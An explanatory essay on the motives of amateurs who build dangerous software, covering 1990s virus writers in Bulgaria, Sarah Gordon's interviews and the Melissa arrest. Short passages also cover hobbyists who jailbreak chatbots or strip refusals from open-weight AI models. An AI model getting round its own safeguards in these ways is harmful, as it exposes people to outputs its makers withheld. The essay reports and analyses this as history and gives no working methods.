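# Amateurs who build dangerous software: motives, norms and what changed their behaviour, from virus writers to open-weight AI hobbyists

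## What counts as an amateur capability demonstration

An amateur capability demonstration is working code, an AI model or a public trial that shows a harmful thing is possible and was produced mainly for reasons other than money. In the 1990s the typical example was a computer virus, whose author, usually a young man, swapped it with other enthusiasts over a telephone line. Other hobbyists wrote code that broke into commercial software and posted it publicly. Since late 2022, newer hobbyists have turned to AI. Some talk chatbots into giving answers they were trained to withhold, and others download AI models and alter them at home until they stop refusing requests.

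Criminals motivated by money are fairly predictable. A gang that steals card numbers will move on when the theft stops being profitable. People who build dangerous things for fun, or to win an argument, are harder to predict, and anyone who wants them to stop has to find out what they get out of it.

### Who is an amateur

The word "amateur" describes a person's reason for doing the work, not their skill, and plenty of amateurs are very good. In 2004 Charles Leadbeater and Paul Miller wrote a pamphlet for the London think-tank Demos about people they called "Pro-Ams". Going by the extracts in *Notes on "The Pro-Am Revolution"*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future, a Pro-Am does something mainly for the love of it, holds to a professional standard, and is unlikely to earn more than a small part of their income from it. Leadbeater and Miller were optimistic about Pro-Ams and had backyard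 astronomers and open-source programmers in mind, but their definition fits a good virus writer just as well.

Whether a demonstration counts as amateur depends on the purpose of that particular piece of work, so people with technical jobs can qualify. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had been provoking chatbots into bad behaviour. Their job titles included senior principal research manager, penetration tester (someone companies hire to attack their own systems) and "inventory at a weed farm", and their employers included Microsoft and Google. A penetration tester who breaks a chatbot on Saturday because it is funny is doing amateur work, even if they attacked a client's network professionally on Friday.

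The line between amateur and professional is harder to draw when people start being paid for something they used to do unpaid. *Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) traces how hackers from the 1990s underground turned themselves into employable security experts over about a decade. Some were presumably doing much the same work at the end as at the start, but with a salary. Deciding whether someone is motivated mainly by something other than money means weighing mixed reasons, and people don't always judge their own reasons well.

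### Building, showing, publishing, spreading

People tend to use the phrase "making a virus" for four different acts. Suppose Marta, a bookkeeper who programs in the evenings, notices that a popular recipe program runs commands hidden in a recipe file.

She uses this to build a recipe that, once opened, copies itself into every other recipe on the machine. She does it on an old laptop with no network connection, so she can hurt only herself. If she had used the computer at work, she would have put her colleagues at risk without their knowing.

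Then she shows it to a dozen people at a computer club, opening the file on her own laptop. Nobody else's machine is involved and nobody loses anything. But twelve people now know the trick is possible, and one of them may be clever enough to rebuild it. Users of the program might even benefit if the company hears about the fault and repairs it.

Next she *publishes* the file on her website, with a note saying it is for study only. Anyone who downloads the file, including people Marta would never have let into the club, can now put everyone who keeps recipes in that program at risk. Her good intentions no longer count for much. If she takes the page down a week later, people who have already downloaded the file will still have their copies.

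Finally, somebody *spreads* it by mailing it to the subscribers of a cookery newsletter. They open it, lose their recipes and waste an afternoon. Strangers have now suffered real damage, and the sender need not have been Marta.

Most of the dispute is over people who publish dangerous software but don't spread it themselves. Sarah Gordon, a researcher who spent years talking to virus writers, reported in *Virus Writers* (1999) that one of their stock defences was that they forced nobody to download or use a virus. She thought this a poor excuse, because an author can't control what other people do with a virus once it is available.

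Gordon's earlier interviews include a case that looks a lot like Marta's. *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994) profiled, among others, a sixteen-year-old who had written some twenty viruses. He believed that three or four had reached the public. He had passed the rest around on underground bulletin boards, which were computers that members dialled into to swap files and messages. One of his viruses turned up on a CD-ROM. He wasn't sure how, but guessed that a local enthusiast had uploaded it to a system in Toronto. He felt "almost sorry" for the people his viruses infected.

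The acts don't always come in order, and people skip some. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris went more or less straight from building a small program to spreading it, and it disrupted the early internet. Inie and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that he wrote it "simply to see if it could be done".

### Three communities

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs or files, and it often needs somebody to open one of them before it runs. A worm also copies itself, but it is a complete program and usually spreads without anyone's help. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US government's standards institute, gives these definitions but warns that real specimens now mix the types so freely that the categories have lost much of their use. The people who wrote such programs for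 pleasure made up the vx (short for "virus exchange") scene, a loose community that wrote, collected and traded viruses, often in groups with names like NuKE or 29A, the group behind the mobile phone worm Cabir. Most of what the scene produced stayed in collections, and only a small share was ever "in the wild", meaning on ordinary users' machines. Organised criminal gangs and governments have since displaced the hobbyists, as Martin (2015) observed in *Throwback Thursday*, published in the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*.

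An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as letting a stranger into a locked account. An exploit written only to show that an attack works, and not to be used on anyone, is called a proof of concept. On Goerzen and Coleman's account, hackers in the 1990s earned much of their respectability by bargaining over full disclosure, the practice of publishing the details of a flaw to everyone at once, often with a working exploit attached. The rival practice, coordinated disclosure, means telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Exploit writers have a defence that virus writers lack. David Chess, a researcher at IBM, told Gordon that publishing an exploit might at least be a valid last resort when a company had ignored a bug report, whereas "viruses don't go away when you just fix a bug". An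 exploit stops working on every machine that installs the fix, but many viruses rely only on the ordinary ability of programs to change files, which no fix can remove.

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Makers use this kind of training to teach models to refuse certain requests, and hobbyists have two ways around it. They can find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what it would normally refuse, without changing the model. Or they can change the weights to produce what they call an uncensored model. Jailbreaking takes no programming.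 Inie and colleagues regard it as the first time in history that people could hack computers in ordinary language, which probably helps explain why their sample included someone from the weed farm.

Marta's four steps carry over to AI models with one adjustment. A model does not copy itself from machine to machine, so spreading means using it on people without their consent, as when someone fakes an intimate picture of a classmate. Publishing means uploading the weights, which is close to irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, says that released weights cannot be recalled, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that others can then use and modify the model without any oversight by the developer.

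### Motives, and what people have tried

Seven motives keep coming up: curiosity and learning, craft and competition, fame, spite, politics, boredom, and the hope of a job. Gordon's virus writers supply examples of nearly all of them. Some were simply curious. Groups competed for turf and put their names on viruses as a kind of flag, and members wanted the approval of their peers, which is fame on a small scale. When anti-virus researchers said the writers were too stupid to make a virus that did some particular thing, a virus that did it, or tried to, would shortly appear. There were political viruses, one of which, Stoned_June4th, seems to refer to the killings in Beijing in 1989. One man who had given it up said his output had been "directly proportional to my level of boredom". Another had thought programming would get him a good job, and it hadn't. (A virus named Ivana, whose author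 used it to tell her that he loved her, fits none of the seven.)

Attempts to change the behaviour fall into roughly three kinds. Outreach means that police, researchers or respected insiders explain the harm to people and perhaps offer them something better to do. Payment means that a company hires them or buys what they find, often through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reported flaws. Legal pressure covers arrests, prosecutions, lawsuits and threats of these. How well each is likely to work depends on the person's motive. A bounty ought to appeal to someone who hopes for a career in security, but it is hard to see what it offers someone making a political point. Legal pressure may even backfire. Gordon thought that being told "thou shalt not" went together with more virus writing, and she cited research which found that friends and family influenced adolescents more than fear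 of the courts did.

Many people also stop without any intervention. Criminologists use the term "ageing out" for the way people give up much of their bad behaviour as they grow up, whether or not anyone makes them. New teenagers take their places, so a scene can stay the same size while nearly everyone in it quits. To say an intervention worked can therefore mean that particular people stopped or that the harmful activity declined, and one can easily be true without the other.

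### How anyone knows

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who chose to talk. For *The Generic Virus Writer*, Gordon sent a survey to 47 virus writers she knew of and got 18 back. Another 43 people from the scene declined the survey but agreed to talk, and three replied with hostility. She admitted that some participants might have claimed viruses they never wrote, or joined in to discredit the study. The chatbot interviews have a similar problem. Everyone in them said they meant no harm, and Inie and colleagues concede that participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal.

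People also misreport their motives when they have no crime to hide. In 1999 an active virus writer told Gordon that anyone who claimed to write viruses for "educational purposes" was lying, and that he thought he had once made that claim himself in an interview. The best explanation he could offer was that it was a hobby, like tennis or collecting stamps.

Memoirs and recollections by insiders have details no outsider could supply, but they tend to come from people for whom things turned out well. Interviewers are also more likely to seek out a hacker who founded a security firm than one who drifted off or went to prison. Follow-up studies can lose difficult cases too. When Gordon kept up with her four original subjects over several years, she lost touch only with the employed adult who both wrote and distributed viruses, whose moral reasoning she had rated as behind the norm for his age.

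Counts depend on what the counter decides to include, even though they seem more solid. Gordon's 1994 figures implied about 4,500 known viruses, of which about 150 were in the wild. A newspaper could have accurately reported either number, but the larger one is a poor guide to how many people had a virus on their computer. Counts of AI models have the same weakness. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from 10a Labs, counts 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and counts repackaged copies separately. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), by Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, had already found 11,598 there. Download figures are no better for counting users, because a download may come from a new user, an automatic script or the same person again.

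The remaining evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons. 10a Labs found that hobbyists and firms produced about 89 original uncensored models a month before a tool automated the process, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool surely contributed, since it accounted for more than half of the output in its first month. How much of the rise it caused is unclear, because the supply of open-weight models to work on was also growing, and we can't observe what would have happened without the tool.

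Many young hackers stop as they get older, which makes it harder to tell whether talking to them works. If police talk to a hundred seventeen-year-old hackers, a good many will have stopped by twenty-one even if the talk had no effect. Measuring the effect requires a comparison group of another hundred similar hackers whom nobody spoke to, and police who already have all two hundred names may not want to leave half of them alone.

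## Bulgarian virus writers and the Virus eXchange bulletin board, from 1988

Around 1990 Bulgaria, a country of about eight million people, was the world's leading source of computer viruses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian `Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported in 1992 that 76 of the 318 viruses of known origin came from there. No Bulgarian law forbade writing or even spreading a virus, so the writers had little reason to hide. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from Vesselin Bontchev, a computer scientist in Sofia who started giving away anti-virus programs in 1988 and wrote an account of the scene in early 1991. He knew what many of the writers said about themselves, but he was also involved himself, and some people thought he had egged the writers on.

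### The first imports

Bulgarians could read about computer viruses before any reached the country. In the spring of 1988 the magazine *Computer for You* translated a German article on the subject. It also published a piece by Bontchev arguing that viruses could not be dangerous. He later conceded that he had overlooked how few PC users are experienced programmers. That autumn, two men brought a real virus, Vienna, to the magazine's office. It had probably entered the country with pirated software.

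Local programmers soon got hold of copies, took them apart, and found nothing mysterious and some rather sloppy work. Vienna added 648 bytes to each program file it infected, and the programmers began shortening it. Some ran its code through a better assembler, the tool that turns a programmer's instructions into machine code. Others trimmed it by hand. Bontchev listed Bulgarian versions of 627, 623, 622, 435, 367, 353 and 348 bytes, and even the shortest did everything the original did. A shorter virus had little practical benefit, so presumably they enjoyed the trimming.

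A careless remark prompted the next virus. The two file-infecting viruses then known in Bulgaria attacked only COM files, the simpler of the two program formats on PCs. Bontchev and his colleagues told a friend, whom Bontchev calls V.B., that they thought the other format, EXE, must be much harder to infect. V.B. soon gave them a virus that infected only EXE files and played "Yankee Doodle" whenever it did so. Having solved the puzzle, he lost interest, wrote no more viruses and went into signal processing.

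### Why they wrote them

A programmer called T.P. wrote a virus, then a program to block it, then a version of the virus that got past the program, and he continued until there were about fifty versions. He said he wanted to try out ideas and learn how the operating system worked. He also took unusual care not to destroy anything. His viruses avoided any EXE file that infection might break, and he rejected one way of evading anti-virus monitors because it could have damaged people's data.

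About a dozen of T.P.'s viruses spread around the world all the same. Few Bulgarians had a computer to themselves, and T.P. shared his with several other people. He warned them what he was doing, but the idea of a virus was so new that nobody took him seriously. He also left infected files on the computer, and the others carried them away. Bontchev called this "criminal negligence". Some users panicked and wiped their own disks. Reports from Germany put the damage from one family of T.P.'s viruses at ten million marks, though Bontchev thought that figure far too high.

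P.D., who lived in Plovdiv, said he wrote viruses only for himself and never released them. Two escaped, and one of these, Terror, caused a large epidemic in Bulgaria. He was very sorry about it and gave anti-virus researchers samples of everything he had written, in case more got out. The samples included a 45-byte virus he had written purely to hold the record for the world's shortest. He eventually found viruses too easy to be interesting and began writing anti-virus programs instead, which Bontchev thought were rather good.

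Two pupils at the mathematical high school in Varna, on the Black Sea, released their viruses on purpose, usually on computers at the school or at a technical university in the city. One of the viruses, Dir II, counted the systems it had infected. Bontchev had evidence that the pair collected infected files and graphed the counts to see whether the spread followed the normal distribution, an experiment that required infecting other people's machines. They told him they did it because it was "so interesting", and there's no reason to doubt them.

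Two programmers at a Sofia laboratory said they had acted out of revenge. They signed their virus, Murphy, with their real names, "Lubo & Ian". They said their boss had refused to pay them for some important work, so they wrote the virus in one night and released it, and it never occurred to them that it would leave the laboratory. Bontchev concluded that it is safer to pay good programmers well. He also noted that revenge carried out in one night didn't explain why the virus had at least four variants. He thought the programmers had copied parts of a more famous virus out of envy.

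Others wanted recognition and found they could get it without infecting anybody. They sent their viruses straight to anti-virus researchers, and once a good anti-virus program listed their work, they often didn't bother to spread it.

### Dark Avenger

Other virus writers envied Dark Avenger. His first virus appeared in the spring of 1989 and contained his name and a line giving its origin as Sofia. It infected programs as soon as a user copied or opened them, which was new. An anti-virus scanner that didn't recognise the virus would therefore spread it to the programs on the disk as it opened each one. Every sixteenth time an infected program ran, the virus overwrote a random part of the disk. The damage built up so slowly that by the time users noticed it, their backups were probably corrupt too.

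According to Bontchev, Dark Avenger explained his destructive code by saying that "destroying data is a pleasure". He also targeted Bontchev. Two of his viruses named Bontchev as their author and froze the computer whenever somebody ran a program with Bontchev's name in it. He also logged on to a bulletin board as Bontchev and uploaded a "universal virus scanner" that infected every file it scanned.

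Dark Avenger came across differently in the messages he exchanged with Sarah Gordon over five months in 1992, which she published in edited form in *Inside the mind of Dark Avenger*. He told her he had started writing viruses because of an article in *Computer for You*. He wanted to know about viruses, and nobody around him could tell him anything. He liked the idea of a program that could go where its author couldn't, since the American government could keep him out of the country but not his virus. He also said that destroying other people's data was wrong and that he was sorry he had done it.

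Gordon asked why, in that case, he had put the destructive code in. He said he hadn't known what else to put in his first virus, and that he had wanted to make people get rid of it. He also said he hadn't thought the data on PCs was worth much. Then he complained about people who owned fast new computers and did nothing with them, while he was lucky to get time on a slow machine without a hard disk. Finally, he said the real answer was that he didn't know.

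Neither version is reliable on its own. He could strike anything he disliked from Gordon's interview, so it shows how he wanted a fairly sympathetic listener to see him. The line about pleasure comes from Bontchev, whom he hated. His actions are better evidence than his words, and not knowing what else to write doesn't explain why he uploaded a fake scanner under an enemy's name. Boredom was also a motive. In an interview that the Christian Science Monitor quoted, he said he had written one virus in under a week to avoid work he hated.

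Some people doubted that Gordon had ever been in touch with Dark Avenger. *Sara Gordon v. Kohntark Part II* (Gordon, 1993) replied to a hacker who called the relationship a scam, and included a statement from Bontchev in her support. Gordon had shown Bontchev the original source code of a virus attributed to Dark Avenger (source code is a program as its author writes it, with labels and comments). Bontchev thought the style matched other Dark Avenger programs he had seen, and considered it very probable, though not proven, that the code was genuine.

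Dark Avenger enjoyed attention. He told Gordon how happy he had been to find his viruses listed in Western anti-virus programs. She had once said on a public forum that she would like a virus named after her, a remark she later regretted. In 1992 he published the Mutation Engine, a component that other writers could add to their own viruses to change the code's appearance with each infection, and he dedicated its demonstration virus to her. He supplied instructions and a telephone number for technical support. According to the podcast Malicious Life, the engine gave inexperienced writers a technique that had been beyond them and forced many security companies to redesign their products.

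Bontchev probably influenced what Dark Avenger did later, if only because so much of it was aimed at him, but he can't have been the original cause. The article that Dark Avenger blamed for his own start was in the spring 1988 issue, which carried the translation from German. Dark Avenger told Gordon that Bontchev's articles were a challenge to virus writers and a guide for beginners, and V.B.'s virus shows that a remark from Bontchev could provoke someone. A critic quoted by Malicious Life complained to Bontchev that listing Dark Avenger's innovations gave him the publicity he craved. Bontchev replied that he had described them because defenders had to redesign their programs to cope with them, and that there was only shame in inventing them.

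### The price of admission

Around 1990 a computer science student at Sofia University, known as T.T., set up a bulletin board called Virus eXchange at home. *Socialist Cyborgs*, by the historian Petrov (2021), dates it to November 1988. Bontchev, writing in early 1991, said it had started about a year before he wrote, which is more plausible because Bulgaria had hardly any viruses to exchange in November 1988.

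Callers could sign in under any name, and the users included a "George Bush" from New York and a "Saddam Hussein" from Baghdad. Anybody could download the anti-virus programs, but to reach the viruses, a caller first had to upload one that the board didn't already have. They could then download the whole collection, which had grown to about 300 viruses, and nobody asked what they wanted it for.

The Virus eXchange bulletin board charged no fee but admitted only people who uploaded a virus missing from its collection. Finding one was easy when the collection was small. As it grew, newcomers had more trouble finding a virus the board lacked, so those who could program had more reason to write one.

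Bontchev's example is W.T., a programmer in Sofia who wrote two viruses and said he did so to test a new idea and to get into the board. W.T. also gave another explanation. When Gordon interviewed Dark Avenger, she mentioned that W.T. had written his first virus to see whether he could, and his second because Bontchev gave him the idea. That explanation doesn't involve the board. He may have had all of these reasons. The reasoning behind the claim that the rule produced new viruses is sensible, but there isn't much evidence for it, because W.T. is the only person Bontchev identified as having written a virus to gain entry. The rule didn't start the scene, since Dark Avenger was already famous when the board opened and T.P. had probably stopped by then.

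The case that the board helped viruses spread is stronger. Somebody uploaded DataLock, a virus from California, and a few weeks later it turned up at the Technical University in Sofia. The board also offered the source code of dozens of viruses. Bontchev thought publishing source code was the most dangerous thing anybody in the field could do, because people with little skill could then make their own virus by changing a few lines. He pointed to Vienna, Jerusalem, Cascade and Amstrad, whose source code was already public. Their variants, more than a hundred in total, made up about 20% of all known viruses.

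Published source code can't explain every variant in that count, because the Bulgarian versions of Vienna came, at least at first, from people who took apart a working copy. The four viruses were also among the older ones, so people had had more time to modify them. Bontchev predicted thousands of new variants within a year. His numbers imply a little over 500 known viruses at the time, and Gordon's total for 1994 was several times larger, so the increase he predicted did come, though somewhat late. Virus groups, including 29A, went on publishing source code for years.

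Gordon returned to the subject in 1996 and quoted a virus writer who doubted that exchange boards were ever "a real incentive for new viruses", a view she heard from many others. He said that by the time viruses became popular in the United States, there were so many that Americans could simply collect them. He added that American boards were full of files that weren't viruses.

He made an exception for the board in Sofia. It had opened when viruses were scarce, and a beginner could learn by downloading the Vienna virus, taking it apart and writing new versions. Bontchev would have agreed with part of this, but he ranked easy access to information as the least important of the causes he gave for virus writing in Bulgaria, because people who decided to write a virus usually knew how already, and original Bulgarian viruses outnumbered the variants. The board probably helped mainly beginners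 and imitators and made little difference to talented virus writers.

### Why Bulgaria

Bontchev blamed conditions in Bulgaria for its virus writing. The state had trained many young programmers and given them little worthwhile to do. Bulgarian industry copied Western computers, and programmers sharpened their skills by breaking the copy protection on Western software. No copyright law covered programs, so an author could expect to sell two or three copies before everybody else pirated the program. By his estimate, a Bulgarian programmer earned 100 to 120 times less than an equally qualified American. The law didn't treat data as property, and victims of a virus thought somebody had played a bad joke on them. On the scale of the training, Petrov reports that by 1987 the communist youth organisation ran more than 530 computer clubs with over 4,000 PCs, and estimated that more than 600,000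 people a year used them.

The account of idle programmers was overstated. Bontchev told Malicious Life many years later that people who had studied computers could certainly get a job, but they couldn't sell software. Dark Avenger told Gordon that conditions in Bulgaria were no more likely to produce virus writers than those in any other Eastern European country.

He was partly right. Bontchev himself thought the rest of the Eastern bloc had similar economic and social conditions, yet he could list only ten Polish viruses and five Hungarian ones, against more than 160 from Bulgaria. If piracy and poor pay were enough, Poland should have had far more. A comparison with the Soviet Union suggests that access to computers also mattered. The Soviet Union had many more programmers than Bulgaria but far fewer computers per person, and a conference in Kiev in late 1990 heard of only a few dozen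 home-grown viruses. Bulgaria had put PCs within reach of many curious teenagers. By 1996 Gordon thought Australia and Scandinavia dominated the virus scene, and programmers there could sell their work and earn a decent living. Poverty may well explain why Dark Avenger was so bitter, but other countries clearly produced virus writers without it.

### How it ended

Bontchev ended his 1991 account with a call to make virus writing and deliberate spreading a crime, which he said was the only way to stop or at least reduce the problem. Yet four of the people he had described, V.B., T.P., P.D. and W.T., had already quit writing viruses without any such law. Apart from Dark Avenger, those he described as still active were mostly school pupils, namely the pair in Varna and a boy in Sofia who called himself the Naughty Hacker and wrote harmless viruses that, for example, bounced a ball across the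 screen. This looks a lot like ageing out, though the group is small and Bontchev is the only source for most of them.

Dark Avenger told Gordon in 1992 that he was no longer interested in writing viruses, and in November 1993 Gordon wrote that he had stopped. According to Malicious Life, she said he had promised her he would stop, so her attention may have both provoked him and helped him stop. Bontchev suspected that Dark Avenger had moved on to breaking into other people's computers. He had also heard that a company sent three men to beat up Dark Avenger after he broke into its network, but didn't know whether this was true.

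By late 1992 the Virus eXchange board seemed to have shut down, according to the Christian Science Monitor, which gave no reason. Elsewhere, the British anti-virus researcher Alan Solomon had talked some operators into closing their boards. In most places he could not threaten them with the law, because possessing and downloading viruses was usually legal. Bontchev thought both should stay legal because anti-virus researchers had to exchange samples too.

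The harm Bulgarian viruses did abroad is hard to measure. In 1991 Bontchev cited an American anti-virus seller's estimate that they caused about a tenth of infections in the United States, although only about eight of the 160 Bulgarian viruses had spread widely in the West. Two years later Gordon called the number of Bulgarian viruses affecting ordinary users very insignificant. Both claims may have been right at the time, but the seller stood to profit from a high estimate, and Gordon was defending Bulgarian programmers against what she saw as press scaremongering.

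In RFE/RL's *Bulgaria* (1998), a report by the US-funded broadcaster, the head of a small state anti-virus institute said that producing viruses was still not a crime in Bulgaria and that nobody there had faced justice for it. Even so, he said, young virus writers no longer wanted to tell the world that they were Bulgarian and hated everyone, as they had a few years earlier. Other outlets for their skills had also appeared. Petrov describes programmers of that generation founding software firms or emigrating to Silicon Valley, though he doesn't say how many of them had written viruses.

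Parliament did not add definitions of computer systems and data to the criminal code until 2002, and the code now has an article on viruses. According to *Cybercrime legislation*, a 2020 Council of Europe guide to the Bulgarian provisions, anybody who introduces a virus into a computer system or network faces a fine of up to 3,000 leva, or up to three years in prison for a repeat offence or considerable damage. The Cyber Policy Portal records that parliament amended the article again in 2017, so the penalties may have changed. The article covers neither writing a virus, which Bontchev had also wanted to outlaw, nor publishing one for others to download.

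## Sarah Gordon's studies of virus writers and the Melissa arrest, 1994–2000

Bontchev wanted a law against writing viruses, but several of the Bulgarians he described stopped without one. Sarah Gordon spent the rest of the 1990s studying whether other virus writers would also stop on their own, and whether arresting some of them would make this happen sooner. Her evidence that most of them grow out of it is fairly good, though it comes from very few people, and her evidence that arrests made no difference is much weaker.

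### Four virus writers and a stolen drug

Gordon got to know virus writers by being civil to them, though she told them she disapproved. She ran her own bulletin board, chatted with them online for years and sometimes met them "at the mall", as she recalled in a Frontline interview from about 2001, *Studying the psychology of virus writers and hackers*.

This didn't win everybody over. Three people answered her 1994 survey with open hostility. According to Ford (2004), in *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security*, the hostility took the form of threats to break her kneecaps and to set off a bomb in her mouth. (Ford is Gordon, who submitted her research for a doctorate under the name Sarah Gordon Ford.)

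The questionnaire covered family, friends, work and schooling, and included some puzzles. One was to find the number that is 30 less than three times itself. One person tried numbers until he found 15, and another wrote out the algebra. Gordon cared more about the method than the answer, because psychologists had linked reasoning skills to moral development.

To measure moral development, Gordon used a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought people move through up to six stages in a fixed order as they grow up. At stage 1, doing right means avoiding punishment, and at stage 2 it means getting what you want or need. People at stage 3 judge an act by its intentions and care about others' feelings. At stage 4 they keep the rules out of a sense of duty, because society depends on them. At stage 5 they see the rules as a contract that should serve everyone's welfare. At stage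 6, which hardly anybody reaches consistently, they follow universal principles they have chosen for themselves. The scale scores the reasons people give, so two people can reach the same verdict and be at different stages.

The classic test is a story about a man called Heinz. His wife is dying of cancer, and a pharmacist charges $2,000 for the one drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the money, so he breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Should he have stolen it?

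Gordon studied four people at length, all of whom had written viruses that reached ordinary users. She asked them about Kohlberg's moral dilemma, in which Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The sixteen-year-old said he should, because it was for a good cause. Gordon put him at stage 2 of moral development, which she considered normal for his age. The college student was eighteen and had started at about fifteen, when he came across a virus called Stoned. He had read Kant, Mill and Aristotle. He said that Heinz should steal the drug and be punished if he was caught, which put him at stage 4, slightly above average. The former virus writer, also in college, said that Heinz clearly shouldn't have stolen the drug under society's rules, but that this wasn't his own moral view, and he wanted a lenient sentence. He scored 4 and 5, and occasionally 6, which was above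 the norm for his age.

The fourth was an adult with a professional job. He also scored stage 4, but Gordon rated him below the norm because she expected an adult to show some stage 5 reasoning. None of the adult virus writers she surveyed showed it regularly, whereas the adults in a comparison group who had never written a virus did.

These scores need some caution. By Kohlberg's definitions, "a good cause" sounds more like stage 3 than stage 2. Gordon also cited research that placed most non-criminals at stages 3 and 4, which would make the adult ordinary. She said the gap between him and the comparison group didn't support any conclusion. The study does show that virus writers weren't all of one type. Many people in the anti-virus business had assumed that they were all malicious and unethical, and a few exceptions are enough to disprove that.

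The two younger writers and the ex-writer shared a rule that destructive code was bad. Asked by Gordon whether his viruses were destructive, the ex-writer answered, "They can't be!" The student admired two well-known virus writers partly because their main viruses did no damage. But the rule covered only what a virus did once it arrived, so it didn't stop any of the three from letting viruses get out, and they felt little responsibility for the infections that followed. Gordon told Frontline that as people grew up, they stopped blaming whoever downloaded a virus.

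The adolescent and the student Gordon studied named no real enemy, while the adults tended to see society as the enemy. The only people anyone mentioned targeting were the makers of anti-virus products. Gordon found only two women in the scene. One was a virus writer's girlfriend, and the other belonged to the group NuKE but may never have written a virus. Many of the men treated women as inferior, and sexual harassment was common, which probably helped keep women away.

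### Two years later

In 1996 Gordon reported on what had become of the four. She had predicted that the student would stop very soon, that the adolescent would drift away slowly, and that the ex-writer would stay out. She thought the adult could easily carry on, since he was past the age when people usually stop.

The student did stop. He had believed that writing viruses was basically fine if he did it harmlessly, and he never meant any of his to reach users. After someone infected by one of them confronted him, he announced publicly that virus writing was harmful and wrong whatever the author intended, and that he was finished with it. His friends in the scene pressed him to come back, but he refused. He told Gordon that he had stayed out mainly because he valued his word, but also because he had little time and no real reason to return. By then he had a responsible job in the software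 industry.

The ex-writer had also stayed out. He said the others didn't hold it against him, since most of them had never written much code. The adult was still distributing viruses.

The adolescent is harder to classify. He was less involved and now told his friends that writing viruses was wrong, but he had moved from writing them to distributing them. In 2004 Ford counted him among three young subjects who had aged out. That seems generous, because distributing other people's viruses can easily do more harm than writing a few and keeping them at home.

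The student's case is the best evidence in the study that talking to virus writers can get them to stop. A stranger whose computer was infected showed him something he had avoided thinking about, and his public announcement made it embarrassing to go back to writing viruses. Still, he is one person, and Gordon already expected him to stop at about that age.

### Ageing out, and what might delay it

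Gordon took the idea of ageing out from criminology. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi had argued that everybody, including chronic offenders, commits less crime as they get older. Other criminologists thought that the earlier someone starts offending, the longer they continue.

Gordon's explanation was that a teenager can know something is wrong and do it anyway, but as he gets older his behaviour catches up with his moral beliefs and his friends influence him less. The ex-writer gave more mundane reasons, saying that he no longer had the time, viruses had started to bore him, and he didn't want the stigma.

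Gordon told Jackson (1999), in *Profiler analyzes the enemy*, that the virus-writing community kept reinventing the wheel because young writers left and other youngsters replaced them.

The stigma matters here because people can only grow out of something if they see something wrong with it. By 1996 Gordon feared that virus writing was becoming respectable. One professor told a conference that he accepted it as an exercise in a security course, and another offered students a virus called Natas to examine. *Wired* magazine had published "Viruses Are Good for You". Websites gave away thousands of viruses to anyone who clicked, whereas callers to the Sofia board had to trade for them. The ex-writer had suggested that demystifying viruses would stop everyone but the malicious. Gordon thought the web had now demystified them, and that people saw less harm in them as a result.

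She also believed that a new kind of virus writer had appeared, one who was older, had a job and kept quiet about the hobby. She didn't expect these writers to outgrow it, because they were already adults. Her evidence was mostly their code. The author of Concept, a virus that spread through Microsoft Word documents, followed a naming convention that Windows programmers used but few of the virus writers she spoke to had heard of. Zhengxi, another virus of the time, was so elaborate that she thought its author could have earned good money writing ordinary software.

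Gordon may have been right, but a bright teenager can learn a naming convention from a book. One virus writer had asked around among his peers, the people Gordon could talk to, and reported a mean age of 20.74.

By 2004 she thought the mood had changed back. Ford wrote that journalists had mostly stopped calling viruses digital graffiti, and that sites which once hosted viruses now had rules against it. She gave her own work much of the credit but offered no figures.

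### The Melissa arrest

David Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, was about thirty in 1999, well past the age at which Gordon expected people to stop writing viruses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002), he used a stolen America Online account to post a Word document to a sex newsgroup, with a message that promised passwords for adult websites. Anyone who opened the document infected their copy of Word. If they also used Microsoft Outlook, the virus mailed itself to the first 50 people in their address book, with a note saying it was the document the recipient had asked for.

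Melissa had spread widely online by 26 March 1999 and overloaded email servers across North America. Police and FBI agents arrested Smith on 1 April. In December he pleaded guilty and accepted that he had caused more than $80 million of damage.

The authorities had caught virus writers before. In November 1995 a British court sentenced Christopher Pile, who called himself the Black Baron, to 18 months in prison. He had pleaded guilty to eleven charges, including one of inciting others to spread his viruses.

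In Taiwan, investigators traced the CIH virus in 1999 to Chen Ing-hau, a young man then serving in the military. He admitted writing it, saying it was for research, but denied spreading it. Prosecutors couldn't charge him without a complaint from a victim and enough evidence that he had spread it on purpose. Meanwhile the company Wahoo beat about 20 rivals to hire him, and its spokeswoman said the chairman considered him "a rare computer professional". Gordon pointed out that young people comparing Chen's treatment with Smith's would get a very mixed message.

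### What virus writers said about it

In 2000 Gordon tried to measure whether prosecutions worked. She planned to ask virus writers about Smith's case before and after his sentencing. This was a reasonable way to test the effect of the sentence, but not of the arrest, because she had no answers from before it.

All eleven people connected with virus writing in Gordon's results said that the arrest had had no impact on the virus-writing community and would have none in the long term. Of the sixteen anti-virus researchers, eight thought it had had an impact, seven thought it hadn't, and one said maybe. Seven expected a long-term impact, six didn't, and three said maybe. A colleague informally polled 25 security professionals on whether sentencing Smith would reduce virus writing. Five said yes, eleven said no and nine said maybe.

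Some of the virus writers' comments weaken their unanimous answer. One guessed that the arrest had frightened off people who might have written viruses for fun, and that it "probably stopped a few kids". Another said some authors had become more careful about whom they gave their work to and about putting their names on it.

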